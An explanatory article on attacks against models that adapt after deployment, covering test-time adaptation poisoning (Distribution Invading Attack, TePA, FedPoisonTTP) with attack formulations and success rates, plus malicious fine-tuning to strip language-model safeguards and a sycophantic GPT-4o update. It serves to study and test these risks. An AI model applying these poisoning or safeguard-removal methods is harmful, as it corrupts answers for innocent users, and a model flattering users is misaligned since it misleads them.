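# Adversarial steering of models that adapt at deployment time

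## How inputs can change a deployed model

Adversarial steering of a model that adapts means sending it data to change the model itself, so that its later answers suit the sender. The attack works only if the model keeps changing after its release.

A machine-learning model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to these values to improve the model's predictions on example data. Usually, the provider then stops training, freezes the parameters and puts the model into service. A frozen model computes each answer from one input and the fixed parameters. If someone uploads a photograph of a road sign while a thousand other people upload noise, the noise doesn't affect the photograph's label.

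Some deployed models adapt, meaning that the data they receive after deployment changes their parameters or internal statistics. An image classifier may adjust to the pictures it receives. A language model may train briefly on a long document before answering a question about it, and a business may pay to train a provider's model on its own records. In-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, is not adaptation because the parameters don't change and the next user gets the same model.

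### Adapting to a test batch

Classifiers lose accuracy when their inputs stop resembling their training data, and fog or a worn sensor can be enough to cause this. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested a standard network on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur. The network misclassified 40.8% of the images at the worst severity. Ordinary retraining would need labels, which aren't available for images that have just arrived.

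Test-time adaptation (TTA) adjusts a model, usually an image classifier, to the unlabeled inputs it is currently serving. Hardware works fastest on many inputs at once, and most versions of TTA rely on this. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* that production systems often group hundreds or thousands of examples before predicting. This leaves some milliseconds to examine the group as a whole. The group that a model processes and adapts to together is called the test batch, and it may contain inputs from several users.

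The simplest form of TTA touches no trained weight at all. A network computes its answer layer by layer, and many image networks include layers that rescale the values passing through, so that each channel (roughly, the output of one feature detector) stays in a familiar range. This operation is batch normalization:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $x$ is one value in the channel, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and variance are the batch normalization statistics. The network keeps a running average of them during training, and in standard practice it uses those stored averages after training. Nado and colleagues note that this has the benefit of making each prediction independent of the rest of the batch. Their own method, a one-line change to the code, instead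 recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from every test batch.

An example with invented numbers shows what that gives up. Suppose four users' inputs produce the values 1, 2, 3 and 2 in some channel. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the third user's 3 normalizes to 1.41, well above average. If the fourth user instead sends an input that produces a 10, the mean rises to 4, the standard deviation rises to about 3.5, and the third user's 3 normalizes to −0.28. The later layers now receive a value of the opposite sign for the third user, even though that user's picture has not changed.

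Tent adds a training step. Having no labels, it trains the network to be more confident, because confident predictions are on the whole more often correct. Its measure of doubt is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90/10 prediction has 0.33. So does a 10/90 prediction, which is the weak spot: low entropy means certainty, and the formula contains nothing about which class is right.

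Tent averages the prediction entropy over the test batch, works out which small parameter changes would lower it, and takes one step in that direction. It changes only the scale and shift applied after each normalization, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists many methods that build on Tent, including some that update only on inputs the model is already fairly sure about.

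The recomputed normalisation statistics affect predictions for the current batch. By default, the entropy step comes after the predictions, so it first affects the next batch. In online use, Wang and colleagues let the updates continue for as long as data arrive. An unusual input can therefore disturb predictions for the rest of its batch and, through the updated scales and shifts, predictions for later users.

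An operator can't use Tent to adapt to each picture separately, because a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on whichever class is already ahead. Wang and colleagues prevent this by optimizing many predictions together over shared parameters, so one user's prediction depends on other users' inputs by design. Other methods adapt to one input at a time. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exclude these methods from *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* because they predict each input independently and so avoid the risk, but note that they usually perform worse than batched methods.

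Operators accept the dependence because the gains are large. In results from 2020 on the artificially damaged photographs, recomputing the statistics cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. Nado and colleagues found that their method performed less well under more natural kinds of change and gave mixed results when combined with pre-training. Tent can also make a model worse without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues moved a classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, adaptation raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

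### Training on a customer's examples

With language models, the familiar route to a changed model is supervised fine-tuning, which resumes training on pairs: an input $x$ and the output $y$ that the trainer wants for it. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about a word long or shorter, and gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters $\Phi$ to raise the probability of each token in each wanted answer:

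$$\max_{\Phi}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_{\Phi}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The formula has no term for whether $y$ is true or safe. That judgment rests with whoever picked the pairs.

A fine-tuning API lets customers choose the training examples for a model that stays on the provider's machines. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's version, in which the customer uploads a set of examples and gets a customized model in return. Each example contains a system message (standing instructions to the model), a user prompt and an assistant's answer. OpenAI is winding the service down, and even active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

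Changing every parameter for every customer is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, worked out the storage for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters: a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would fill about 35 terabytes. Their low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction beside them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ the adapted layer uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

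in which $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, so that their product has the shape of $W_0$ but contains far fewer free numbers. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, holds about 151 million values. If $B$ has two columns and $A$ two rows, training adjusts about 49,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original was. In one of their configurations the trained part took up 35 megabytes, and a hundred customized models then needed 354 gigabytes in total.

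The matrices $A$ and $B$ form an adapter, and a provider can keep one copy of the big model in memory and swap adapters as requests come in. One customer's adapter has no effect on another customer's answers, and removing it restores the original model. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on the models they tried, so an adapter that takes up very little disk space can still greatly change the model's behavior.

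### Training while answering

Test-time training (TTT) of a language model means training it for a few steps on a request, or on data that comes with the request, before or while it answers. Researchers had already used the term for image classifiers, and an older name for the idea is dynamic evaluation. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) cites an early result in which a model lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 18.3 to 16.4 by training on the text it was reading.

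In the plainest version the training material is the prompt. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write the update for each token as

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

The loss $\ell_t$ is large when the model, with its current weights $W_{t-1}$, predicts the $t$-th token badly. The gradient $\nabla \ell_t$ points in a direction that increases this loss, so the model changes its weights by a step of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction. The weights come to hold a compressed record of what the model has read. In the full system, the model takes one step about every thousand tokens and changes only certain layers in the last quarter of the network. Each block that changes also has a second layer that stays fixed to preserve what the model learned in its original training. If the answer is long enough, the model also trains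 on its own output. The method is attractive because it is fast. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters ran 2.7 times faster than one with conventional full attention.

Other versions train on data other than the prompt. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, use the few worked examples that a user supplies with a problem. The system uses each example in turn as a practice question, with the rest as demonstrations, and trains a fresh LoRA adapter on these exercises before it attempts the real question. This raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 50.5% to 57.8%. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, instead search a database of 210 million text sequences for the passages nearest to the request and take one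 training step on each. The user neither writes nor sees these passages. Training on twenty of them gave most of the benefit.

Hardt and Sun reset the parameters to their original values after each request. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, treat this reset as standard practice. Hardt and Sun note that changes could instead accumulate across requests, but that this would make sense only if each request resembled the one before.

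It is hard to judge how close any of this is to ordinary products, since the published work comes mostly from researchers using open models. But TTT is becoming easier to apply. Many earlier designs needed models originally trained for it. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, present a method that works on models as released, and report gains of about 3 to 4 points on a long-context benchmark across four models. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* reports results for models with up to 27 billion parameters, again with a reset after each document.

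### Four questions to ask of an adaptive system

Chat providers can also collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers and periodically train the model to make well-rated responses more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that included a new training signal from such votes. The model became sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and the full rollback took around 24 hours. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the shift to a combination of changes and said that user feedback had likely amplified it. Nobody had attacked the model, but votes from some users had helped to change it for everyone, and OpenAI's evaluations before launch had generally looked good.

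These systems are built in very different ways. The differences that matter for judging whether one is safe are what changes, who supplies the data, how long the change lasts, and who gets answers from the changed model.

| System | What changes | Who supplies the data | How long it lasts | Who gets the changed model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test batch | Batch normalization statistics; in Tent, also scales and shifts | Everyone with an input in the batch | Statistics: one batch. Scales and shifts: until the operator resets them | Everyone in the batch; with Tent, later users too |
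| Customer's fine-tuned model | An adapter, or all the weights of a private copy | The customer, and anyone whose text the customer collected | Until the customer or provider retires the model | The customer and the customer's own users |
| Per-request update (TTT) | An adapter or selected layers | The requester; with retrieval, also the authors of the stored text | One request, if the system resets | The requester |
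| Learning from user ratings | The main model's weights | Any user who votes | Until a later update or a rollback | All users |

Small decisions by the operator can move a system from one row toward another. If a TTT service stopped resetting its model, to save time or to let the model improve, it would begin to resemble the bottom row, where every user supplies data that affects every later user. A TTA service that gave each customer a separate batch and separate parameters would look more like the second row. The reset policy and the rule for who shares a batch therefore matter more than the method's name, and a reviewer should ask for both in writing.

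### Three attackers

A user can harm other users when the data one person supplies affects the answers another person gets. This is possible when a model adapts to shared test batches or learns from ratings. The victim is a benign user, meaning someone who sends ordinary inputs and has no part in the attack, so inspecting the victim's request would reveal nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues built the first such attack on test-time adaptation (TTA), the Distribution Invading Attack. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable attack that uses only prompts and votes.

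When the same person supplies the data and receives the answers, the attacker is a customer misusing their own model. Malicious fine-tuning means using fine-tuning access to remove a model's safeguards or make it behave harmfully. It is called covert fine-tuning when the provider's checks do not flag the training data as harmful. Isolating customers from one another does not prevent this, because the attacker wants the model that the provider gives them. The harm falls on people outside the arrangement or on the customer's own users. Pelrine and colleagues consider both a developer who asks the model harmful questions directly and one who builds a model to mislead its users. When a model updates for each request, the requester is in the same position on a smaller scale, and Antonelli and colleagues study that case.

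The remaining attacker is an outsider who plants material in an innocent customer's data. This attacker is easy to overlook because the table mentions them only in passing, in the column on who supplies the data. Customers seldom write all their training data themselves. A company that fine-tunes a support assistant on past conversations, for example, is training on text from anyone who ever opened a chat window. Pelrine and colleagues raise the possibility of such an attack for any fine-tuning data that comes from users. A retrieval system like Hardt and Sun's can be attacked in a similar way if strangers can add documents to the database. In these cases the customer is the provider's ally, because they want the bad examples found and may know far better than the provider what their data should look like.

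Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers know the current model in full, while grey-box attackers know only part of it, such as the original model before adaptation. Knowledge of the original is a natural assumption when the operator started from a public download. Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR). For classifiers, this is the share of attacked inputs that get the result the attacker wants, and for language models, it is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. ASR@10 is a stricter test of the defense because it counts an attack as successful if the model answers the harmful request at least once in ten attempts.

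Evasion is an older kind of attack that looks similar but calls for different precautions. The attacker alters their own input so that a frozen model gets it wrong, for instance by adding a faint pattern to a picture. The model's parameters don't change, and the error is limited to that input. An attack through adaptation can cause errors on inputs that nobody has altered, so a test that only perturbs inputs and checks the answers to those same inputs will miss those errors.

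Poisoning before deployment changes a model by putting bad examples into its original training set. The attacker needs a way into the training data, and the provider can examine the finished model before anyone uses it. Wu and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, only needs to submit unlabeled inputs to a running service. An outsider who poisons a customer's data uses much the same technique as a classic poisoner, but on a base model that has already passed its safety tests. Those tests cover only the parameters at the time of testing, and an adaptive system's parameters may change within hours.

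## How one user's inputs change another user's predictions

When a model adapts to a shared test batch, one user's input can change another user's prediction before either of them gets an answer. In the simplest case, this happens only through the batch's mean and standard deviation.

### One extreme value in one channel

Consider one channel of a batch normalization layer and a test batch of twenty inputs. Nineteen inputs come from benign users, and their values in this channel have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The twentieth comes from an attacker, whose picture produces a value of 20. The layer recomputes the mean:

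$$\mu=\frac{19\times 0+20}{20}=1$$

The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the standard deviation becomes

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{19\times 1+20^2}{20}-1^2}=\sqrt{19.95}\approx 4.47$$

Suppose one benign picture produced a value of 1. With only the nineteen benign inputs, it would have stayed at 1, well above average. The layer now rescales it to (1 − 1)/4.47 = 0. A benign 2 becomes 0.22, and a benign −1 becomes −0.45. Every benign value has changed, and the differences between them have shrunk to less than a quarter of their former size.

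A more extreme value does more damage but gives the attacker less control. If the attacker's picture produced 1,000, all the benign values would land close to −0.23 and would barely differ from one user's picture to another's. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to disturb many channels by the right amounts, so targeted attacks use carefully computed inputs.

Wu and colleagues work out how sensitive one input's rescaled value is to another input. Let $x_m$ be the malicious value, $\hat{x}_m$ and $\hat{x}_t$ the rescaled values of the attacker and the victim, and $n$ the number of inputs in the batch. Holding the victim's own value fixed,

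$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_t}{\partial x_m}=-\frac{1+\hat{x}_t\,\hat{x}_m}{n\,\sigma}$$

(Their appendix prints a minus sign before the product, which looks like a mistake. In a batch of two, the rescaled values are always 1 and −1, so the sensitivity must be zero, which requires a plus sign.) The $n$ in the denominator helps the operator, because a single input has a tenth as much influence in a batch of 200 as in a batch of 20. Attackers compensate by sending several inputs and by disturbing many channels and layers at once.

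The disturbance then spreads to later layers. Many networks set negative values to zero after normalization. If we assume for simplicity that the learned scale and shift leave the values unchanged, the network kept every benign value above 0 before the attack and now keeps only those above 1. A picture with a value of 0.5 therefore no longer contributes to the later layers.

The next layer adds channels together with fixed weights. Suppose it computes twice this channel minus another, and a user's picture gives 1 in both. Without the attacker, the result is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. With the attacker, it is 2 × 0 − 1 = −1, even if the second channel is undisturbed. A later normalization layer would subtract a shift that all the users shared, but it can't restore the values that became zero or the first channel's contribution relative to the second. It also computes its own mean and variance from a batch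 that still contains the attacker's input, so the attacker can interfere again. The three networks that Wu and colleagues tested on the CIFAR benchmarks have between 16 and 28 of these layers. By the end, the class scores of an unaltered picture may have moved far enough to change its label.

### Bending the update

Methods such as Tent also take a training step, which gives the attacker a second way to change other users' predictions. The step follows the average gradient over the batch, so every malicious input contributes to it.

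A toy model with two classes shows the effect. The model gives each picture a score $z$, positive for "stop sign" and negative for "speed limit", and converts it into a probability $p$ of a stop sign. Let the only trainable parameter be a shift $\beta$ that the model adds to everyone's score. The step that lowers the average entropy is then

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i z_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

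Each picture pulls the shift toward the class the model already favors for that picture. If the benign pictures lean equally in both directions, their pulls cancel. An attacker who adds pictures that all lean toward "stop sign" makes $\beta$ grow. Pictures that the model is certain about hardly pull, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. Pictures that the model is roughly 80% sure about pull the most.

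The model starts the next batch with the larger $\beta$. A speed-limit sign that was just on the correct side of the decision boundary may now be misclassified, even though the attacker sent nothing in that batch.

### The attack as a two-level problem

Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack covers both routes. They divide the model's parameters into three groups: the batch normalization statistics $\theta_B$, the parameters $\theta_A$ that the adaptation method trains, and the rest, $\theta_F$, which stay fixed. The test batch $X$ contains the malicious inputs $X_{mal}$ and the benign ones. The attacker looks for the malicious inputs that solve

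$$\min_{X_{mal}}\; L\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta^*(X))\big)$$

where $\theta^*(X)$ is the model after it has adapted to the whole batch:

$$\theta^*(X)=\theta_A^*\cup\theta_B'\cup\theta_F,\qquad \theta_B'=\{\mu(X),\sigma^2(X)\},\qquad \theta_A^*=\arg\min_{\theta_A} L_{TTA}(X;\theta_A,\theta_B',\theta_F)$$

In the outer problem, the attacker tries to minimize $L$. The inner problem is the operator's ordinary adaptation, which minimizes its own loss $L_{TTA}$, such as Tent's entropy. The attack is awkward to compute because every change to a malicious picture also changes the solution of the inner problem.

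The attacker's goal determines $L$. In a targeted attack, $L$ is small when the model gives one chosen benign picture a particular wrong label. In an indiscriminate attack, $L$ falls as the model's loss on all the benign pictures rises. A stealthy targeted attack adds a second term to the targeted one:

$$L=\ell\big(f(x_{tgt};\theta^*),\dot{y}\big)+\omega\,\ell\big(f(X_{other};\theta^*),y_{other}\big)$$

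$\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $x_{tgt}$ is the victim's picture and $\dot{y}$ is the label the attacker wants for it. The second term measures the errors on everyone else's pictures, and $\omega$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping those errors low.

The inner level matters very little because adaptation methods usually take one small step per batch, which leaves the trained parameters almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore treat $\theta_A$ as fixed and recompute only the statistics, which depend directly on the inputs. The attack then becomes an ordinary optimization problem. The attacker runs the batch through the model, calculates how each pixel of the malicious pictures affects $L$, adjusts the pixels within the valid range, and repeats.

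In a direct comparison, the success rates of the simplified and full attacks generally differed by less than one percentage point, and the full attack took about ten times as long. The simplified attack also doesn't require knowing which adaptation method the operator uses. Networks without batch normalization layers are an exception, because an attacker can then target only the training step.

### How often it worked

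Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of artificially damaged photographs at medium severity: CIFAR-10-C with ten classes, CIFAR-100-C with a hundred, and ImageNet-C, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes. Each test batch held 200 inputs. In each trial they picked a benign picture and a target label at random, and counted the attack as successful only if the model assigned that label to the picture. They tried six adaptation methods: recomputing the statistics alone, Tent, and four pseudo-label methods, which train the model on its own predicted labels.

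| Benchmark | Malicious share of the batch | ASR, statistics only | ASR, Tent | Lowest ASR among the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 25.9% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 55.5% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 92.8% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5% | 46.8% | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10% | 93.7% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
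| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 80.8% | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best-known result from this work, a success rate of over 92% when the attacker controls 5% of the batch, applies to all six methods on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, attacks using the same share succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Having more classes seems to help the attacker. The two CIFAR benchmarks use the same image size and type of network, but when the model only recomputed its statistics, attacks using 10% of the batch succeeded in 94% of trials with a hundred classes and 55% with ten.

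Tent's training step gives some protection in the middle of the range. On CIFAR-100-C with a 10% share, it lowered the attack's success rate by 21 points compared with recomputing the statistics alone. The simplified attack leaves out this step, but that does not appear to explain the drop, because the full two-level version includes the step and did no better, at 72.3%. With a 20% share, the protection disappeared.

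Attack success also depended on the type of network. Wu and colleagues' revised guess was that extra batch normalization layers make a model easier to attack only when the attacker controls enough of the batch. Their first guess had not included that condition. On CIFAR-10-C, against the version that only recomputes statistics, attackers who controlled 20% of the batch succeeded 94% of the time on a network with 25 such layers and 79% of the time on one with 16. With 5% of the batch, the rates were about 16% and 42%. Training on heavily altered pictures, a common way to make classifiers more robust, helped little. On ImageNet-C, attackers with 5% of the batch still succeeded in more than 91% of trials.

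When malicious inputs made up 20% of the batch, the indiscriminate attack raised the error rate on benign pictures from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, a 10% share raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%. These figures are for recomputed statistics alone, and Tent's were a few points lower. An operator who checks accuracy on pictures with known labels would notice a jump of this size.

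A stealthy targeted attack is much harder to notice. When malicious inputs made up 20% of a CIFAR-10-C batch, Wu and colleagues got the chosen wrong label in more than 75% of trials while reducing accuracy on other users' images by only about 2 percentage points. Average accuracy over the whole batch would change very little, even though one user had received the label the attacker chose.

The attack can also work when the malicious pictures look normal. Wu and colleagues limited the changes to ones that are nearly invisible to a person, and still reached a success rate of almost 100% on ImageNet-C with 16% of the batch. They also disguised the attack as weather by adding carefully computed snow to pictures in a batch that was already full of snow. With 10% of the batch, the snow attack succeeded in 64% to 68% of trials and a fog version in 72% to 84%, while the undisguised attack always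 succeeded.

### What the attacker had to know

The main experiments assume that the attacker has white-box access to the model in its state just before the batch arrives and can read the benign inputs in the batch. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example of someone who could read those inputs. For the indiscriminate and stealthy goals, the attacker also needs the correct labels of the benign pictures, which a person could often supply by looking at the pictures. The attacker doesn't need the training data.

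These are strong assumptions for a public service. Tent changes the model's parameters as traffic comes in, so a stolen copy gradually goes out of date. The attacker would also need time to see the other inputs, compute the malicious ones with many passes through the model, and get them into the same batch. There is almost no time for this in a live service that fills and processes a batch in milliseconds, but there is plenty in an overnight job that works through a folder of uploaded pictures.

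In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might struggle to learn the full contents of a batch, since some users keep their uploads secret. For the final version, they added trials in which the attacker used stand-in images, and the attack was weaker but still worked.

The 2023 results started this line of work by showing that an attacker who controls a minority of inputs can choose the label a model gives to a picture the attacker never touches. They aren't an estimate of the risk to a service running today, because they come from benchmark networks, artificially damaged images and the adaptation methods of the time. Wu and colleagues expect that an attacker would have to redesign the attack for methods that neither recompute batch statistics nor train on the model's own predictions.

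### Poisoning a model the attacker can't see

Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, assume an attacker with much less access. The attacker can submit pictures but can't see the model's parameters or answers, doesn't know its architecture and can't control when the pictures arrive. The attacker does know which adaptation method the operator uses and has a dataset that resembles the model's training data. Cong and colleagues consider knowledge of the method realistic because operators should choose public methods that others have examined for security. With this weaker access, their attack, TePA, makes the model's predictions worse in general but doesn't control which label any user gets.

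The attacker first trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the model under attack. Without contacting the real service, the attacker then computes pictures that produce a large adaptation loss on the surrogate, and submits them to the service among other users' pictures. The attack relies on transfer, meaning that inputs that mislead one network tend to mislead others trained on similar data. Cong and colleagues trained their surrogates on pictures from a different source than the target's training set. Against Tent, they also used a different type of network from the target, and the attack still worked.

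What counts as a harmful picture depends on the adaptation method, and Cong and colleagues attacked four:

- Rotation training updates the model by having it guess how far a picture has been turned. (This is the older, image-classifier sense of "test-time training".) The malicious pictures make the surrogate guess wrongly in all four orientations.
- DUA keeps a running average of the batch normalization statistics and updates it with each new picture. Random noise is enough to disturb it, so this attack needs no surrogate.
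- Tent minimizes entropy, and the malicious pictures make the surrogate as unsure as possible.
- RPL resembles Tent but uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The pictures made for Tent work here as well.

The most quoted result is a drop in accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% after ten malicious images, which the attacker made using only noise. The paper's introduction attributes this drop to rotation training, but the detailed results list it under DUA, on uncorrupted images with a hundred classes.

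DUA's update rule explains why so few pictures are enough:

$$\hat{\mu}_t=(1-m_t)\,\hat{\mu}_{t-1}+m_t\,\mu_t$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the stored mean, $\mu_t$ is the mean from the newest picture and slightly altered copies of it, and $m_t$ is the weight given to the new statistics. The stored variance is updated the same way. In Cong and colleagues' setup, $m_t$ starts at about 0.1 and decays toward 0.005. After ten pictures, more than half of the stored mean comes from them.

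A model that has been running for a while is therefore much harder to disturb. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, fifty malicious inputs lowered a fresh DUA model's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.0%. After five hundred clean pictures, the same attack lowered it only from 67.0% to 65.1%. If a reset also restores the high starting weight, the model is most vulnerable just after the reset.

Cong and colleagues measured Tent's accuracy on non-malicious test pictures, so Tent computed its statistics from non-malicious inputs at that point. Any remaining damage must have come through the trained scales and shifts, which the Distribution Invading Attack largely leaves alone. Causing this damage took far more input than that attack needs. After forty batches of 200 malicious pictures each, Tent's accuracy had fallen by 12.5 points on foggy CIFAR-10 pictures and by 15.2 on low-contrast ones. RPL lost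 7.7 and 10.1 points under the same treatment. An attacker is unlikely to fill forty batches in a row, so a mixed stream is a more useful test. When about a fifth of the inputs were malicious, Tent lost between 2.9 and 11.6 points, depending on the kind of picture.

### How long the damage lasts

After the attack, Cong and colleagues fed the models clean pictures to see whether they recovered. Clean inputs improve an adapting model even if it was never attacked, so the fairest comparison is with an unattacked model that received the same clean pictures. The figures below are accuracies on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures.

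| Method | Malicious inputs | Before | Right after | Clean inputs that followed | Accuracy then | Same clean inputs, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation training | 100 pictures | 62.9% | 26.0% | 500 pictures | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| DUA | 100 pictures | 58.1% | 46.3% | 500 pictures | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| Tent | 40 batches | 63.9% | 57.4% | 40 batches | 60.9% | 68.9% |
| RPL | 40 batches | 63.9% | 59.6% | 40 batches | 62.7% | 65.6% |

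The attack harmed rotation training most, which Cong and colleagues attribute to how much of the network it updates. After a hundred malicious pictures, the first fifty clean ones raised the model's accuracy only to 29.5%. It was still about 2 points behind the unattacked model after 2,000 clean pictures and caught up only by 5,000, so the attack affected thousands of later predictions.

DUA recovered almost completely within five hundred images, but Tent did not recover in the time tested. Right after the attack, Tent's accuracy was 6.5 points below where it started. Forty clean batches later, its accuracy had risen but was 8 points below that of the unattacked model. An operator watching only Tent's accuracy might have concluded that the model was recovering.

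Clean traffic before an attack helps a model that adapts by rotation training less than one that adapts by DUA. Five thousand clean images raised the rotation-trained model's accuracy by 8.5 points, and one hundred malicious images then lowered it by 22.6 points.

Accuracy can also fall without an attacker. When Cong and colleagues adapted a model to one kind of image damage and tested it on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The malicious images lowered it consistently and by the most. These are again early results on small networks and small images. They show that an outsider can damage an adapting model without seeing it, but not how likely that is today.

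### Spreading harm through shared updates

Giving each user a separate batch does not stop one user's inputs from affecting another's predictions if the users' models share parameter updates. In federated learning, many devices train copies of one model on their own data and send only the parameter changes to a server, which averages them and sends out a new shared model. In federated test-time personalization, the same exchange happens while the devices adapt to the unlabeled inputs they receive in use.

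Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, study an attacker who controls some of the devices. The server's update is

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta\theta_i^t$$

where $\Delta\theta_i^t$ is the change from device $i$, $n_i$ is the number of inputs behind it, and $\eta$ is a step size. A device that supplies a tenth of the data has a tenth of the influence on the model that everyone receives next. The attacker needs no access to anyone else's pictures, because the averaging carries the harm to them.

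In this grey-box attack, the attacker sees each shared model the server sends out, but not the other devices' data or updates. The attacker uses the sequence of past models to estimate what the other devices usually contribute and predict the next shared model. The malicious pictures are designed to make that predicted model adapt badly while producing internal feature statistics similar to those of ordinary pictures. This similarity makes them harder to spot and, Iftee and colleagues argue, more likely to affect devices that see different kinds of images.

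The attacker is described as having a single device, but in the main experiment five of the ten devices were malicious, and half the inputs on each malicious device were poisoned. With ordinary averaging and Tent, accuracy on the honest devices fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. With CoTTA, an adaptation method that updates more parameters, it fell from 81.6% to 74.8% and from 65.9% to 50.7%, respectively. Three other ways of combining the updates gave almost the same results, but none was designed to resist malicious devices.

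Sharing between devices doesn't explain all of the apparent harm. Iftee and colleagues also ran the experiment without sharing, so a malicious device couldn't affect an honest one. On CIFAR-100-C, honest devices were still less accurate in the attack condition, by 1.4 points with Tent and 4.5 with CoTTA. Subtracting these differences leaves about 11.6 points of harm for Tent and 10.8 for CoTTA. The results therefore give little reason to think that CoTTA spreads more harm than Tent, even though its raw losses are larger.

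An operator can decide whether to adapt by comparing the attacked system with a frozen model. On CIFAR-100-C, a frozen model scored 53.2% on the honest devices' images. Tent scored 55.2% under attack, so the attack removed nearly all the benefit of adapting, and CoTTA under attack did worse than the frozen model. On CIFAR-10-C, the frozen model scored only 56.7%, and adapting was still well worthwhile even when half the devices were malicious.

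As the batch on each device shrank from 200 inputs to 10, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100-C fell from 63.5% to 47.0%. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to each poisoned input carrying more weight in a smaller batch. But half the inputs were poisoned at every batch size, and small batches give noisy statistics even without an attacker, so the attack may account for only part of the fall.

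They also ran the two older attacks in the same federated setup, with Tent and the attacker's partial view of the system. On CIFAR-10-C, the honest devices' accuracy was 81.0% under the Distribution Invading Attack, almost the same as without an attack. TePA lowered it to 79.0% and the new attack to 78.0%. On CIFAR-100-C, the figures in the same order were 65.9%, 56.9% and 55.2%, against 68.1% without an attack. The smaller effect of the Distribution Invading Attack fits the way it works, since it mainly disturbs the statistics of the batch containing the malicious inputs, and honest devices compute their own statistics from their own pictures. TePA is designed to corrupt the training step, whose results the devices share.

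## Testing a model that adapts to its incoming data

The Distribution Invading Attack is strong when the attacker's inputs share a batch with the target's but weak otherwise, so an operator can learn little from a published success rate without knowing what the testers allowed the attacker to do.

### What a test has to fix

Seven assumptions do most of the work, and a tester should settle each one before running anything:

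- Does the attacker know the current weights, or only the original ones?
- Can the attacker see the benign inputs?
- Does the attacker know the true labels, and for whose pictures? Anyone can label their own.
- What share of the batch, or of the whole stream, does the attacker supply?
- Do the malicious inputs arrive in the victims' batch, in separate batches, or before any benign user shows up?
- How much may the attacker alter a picture? This matters if a person or a filter inspects inputs.
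- Does the tester count errors in the attacked batch or in later ones?

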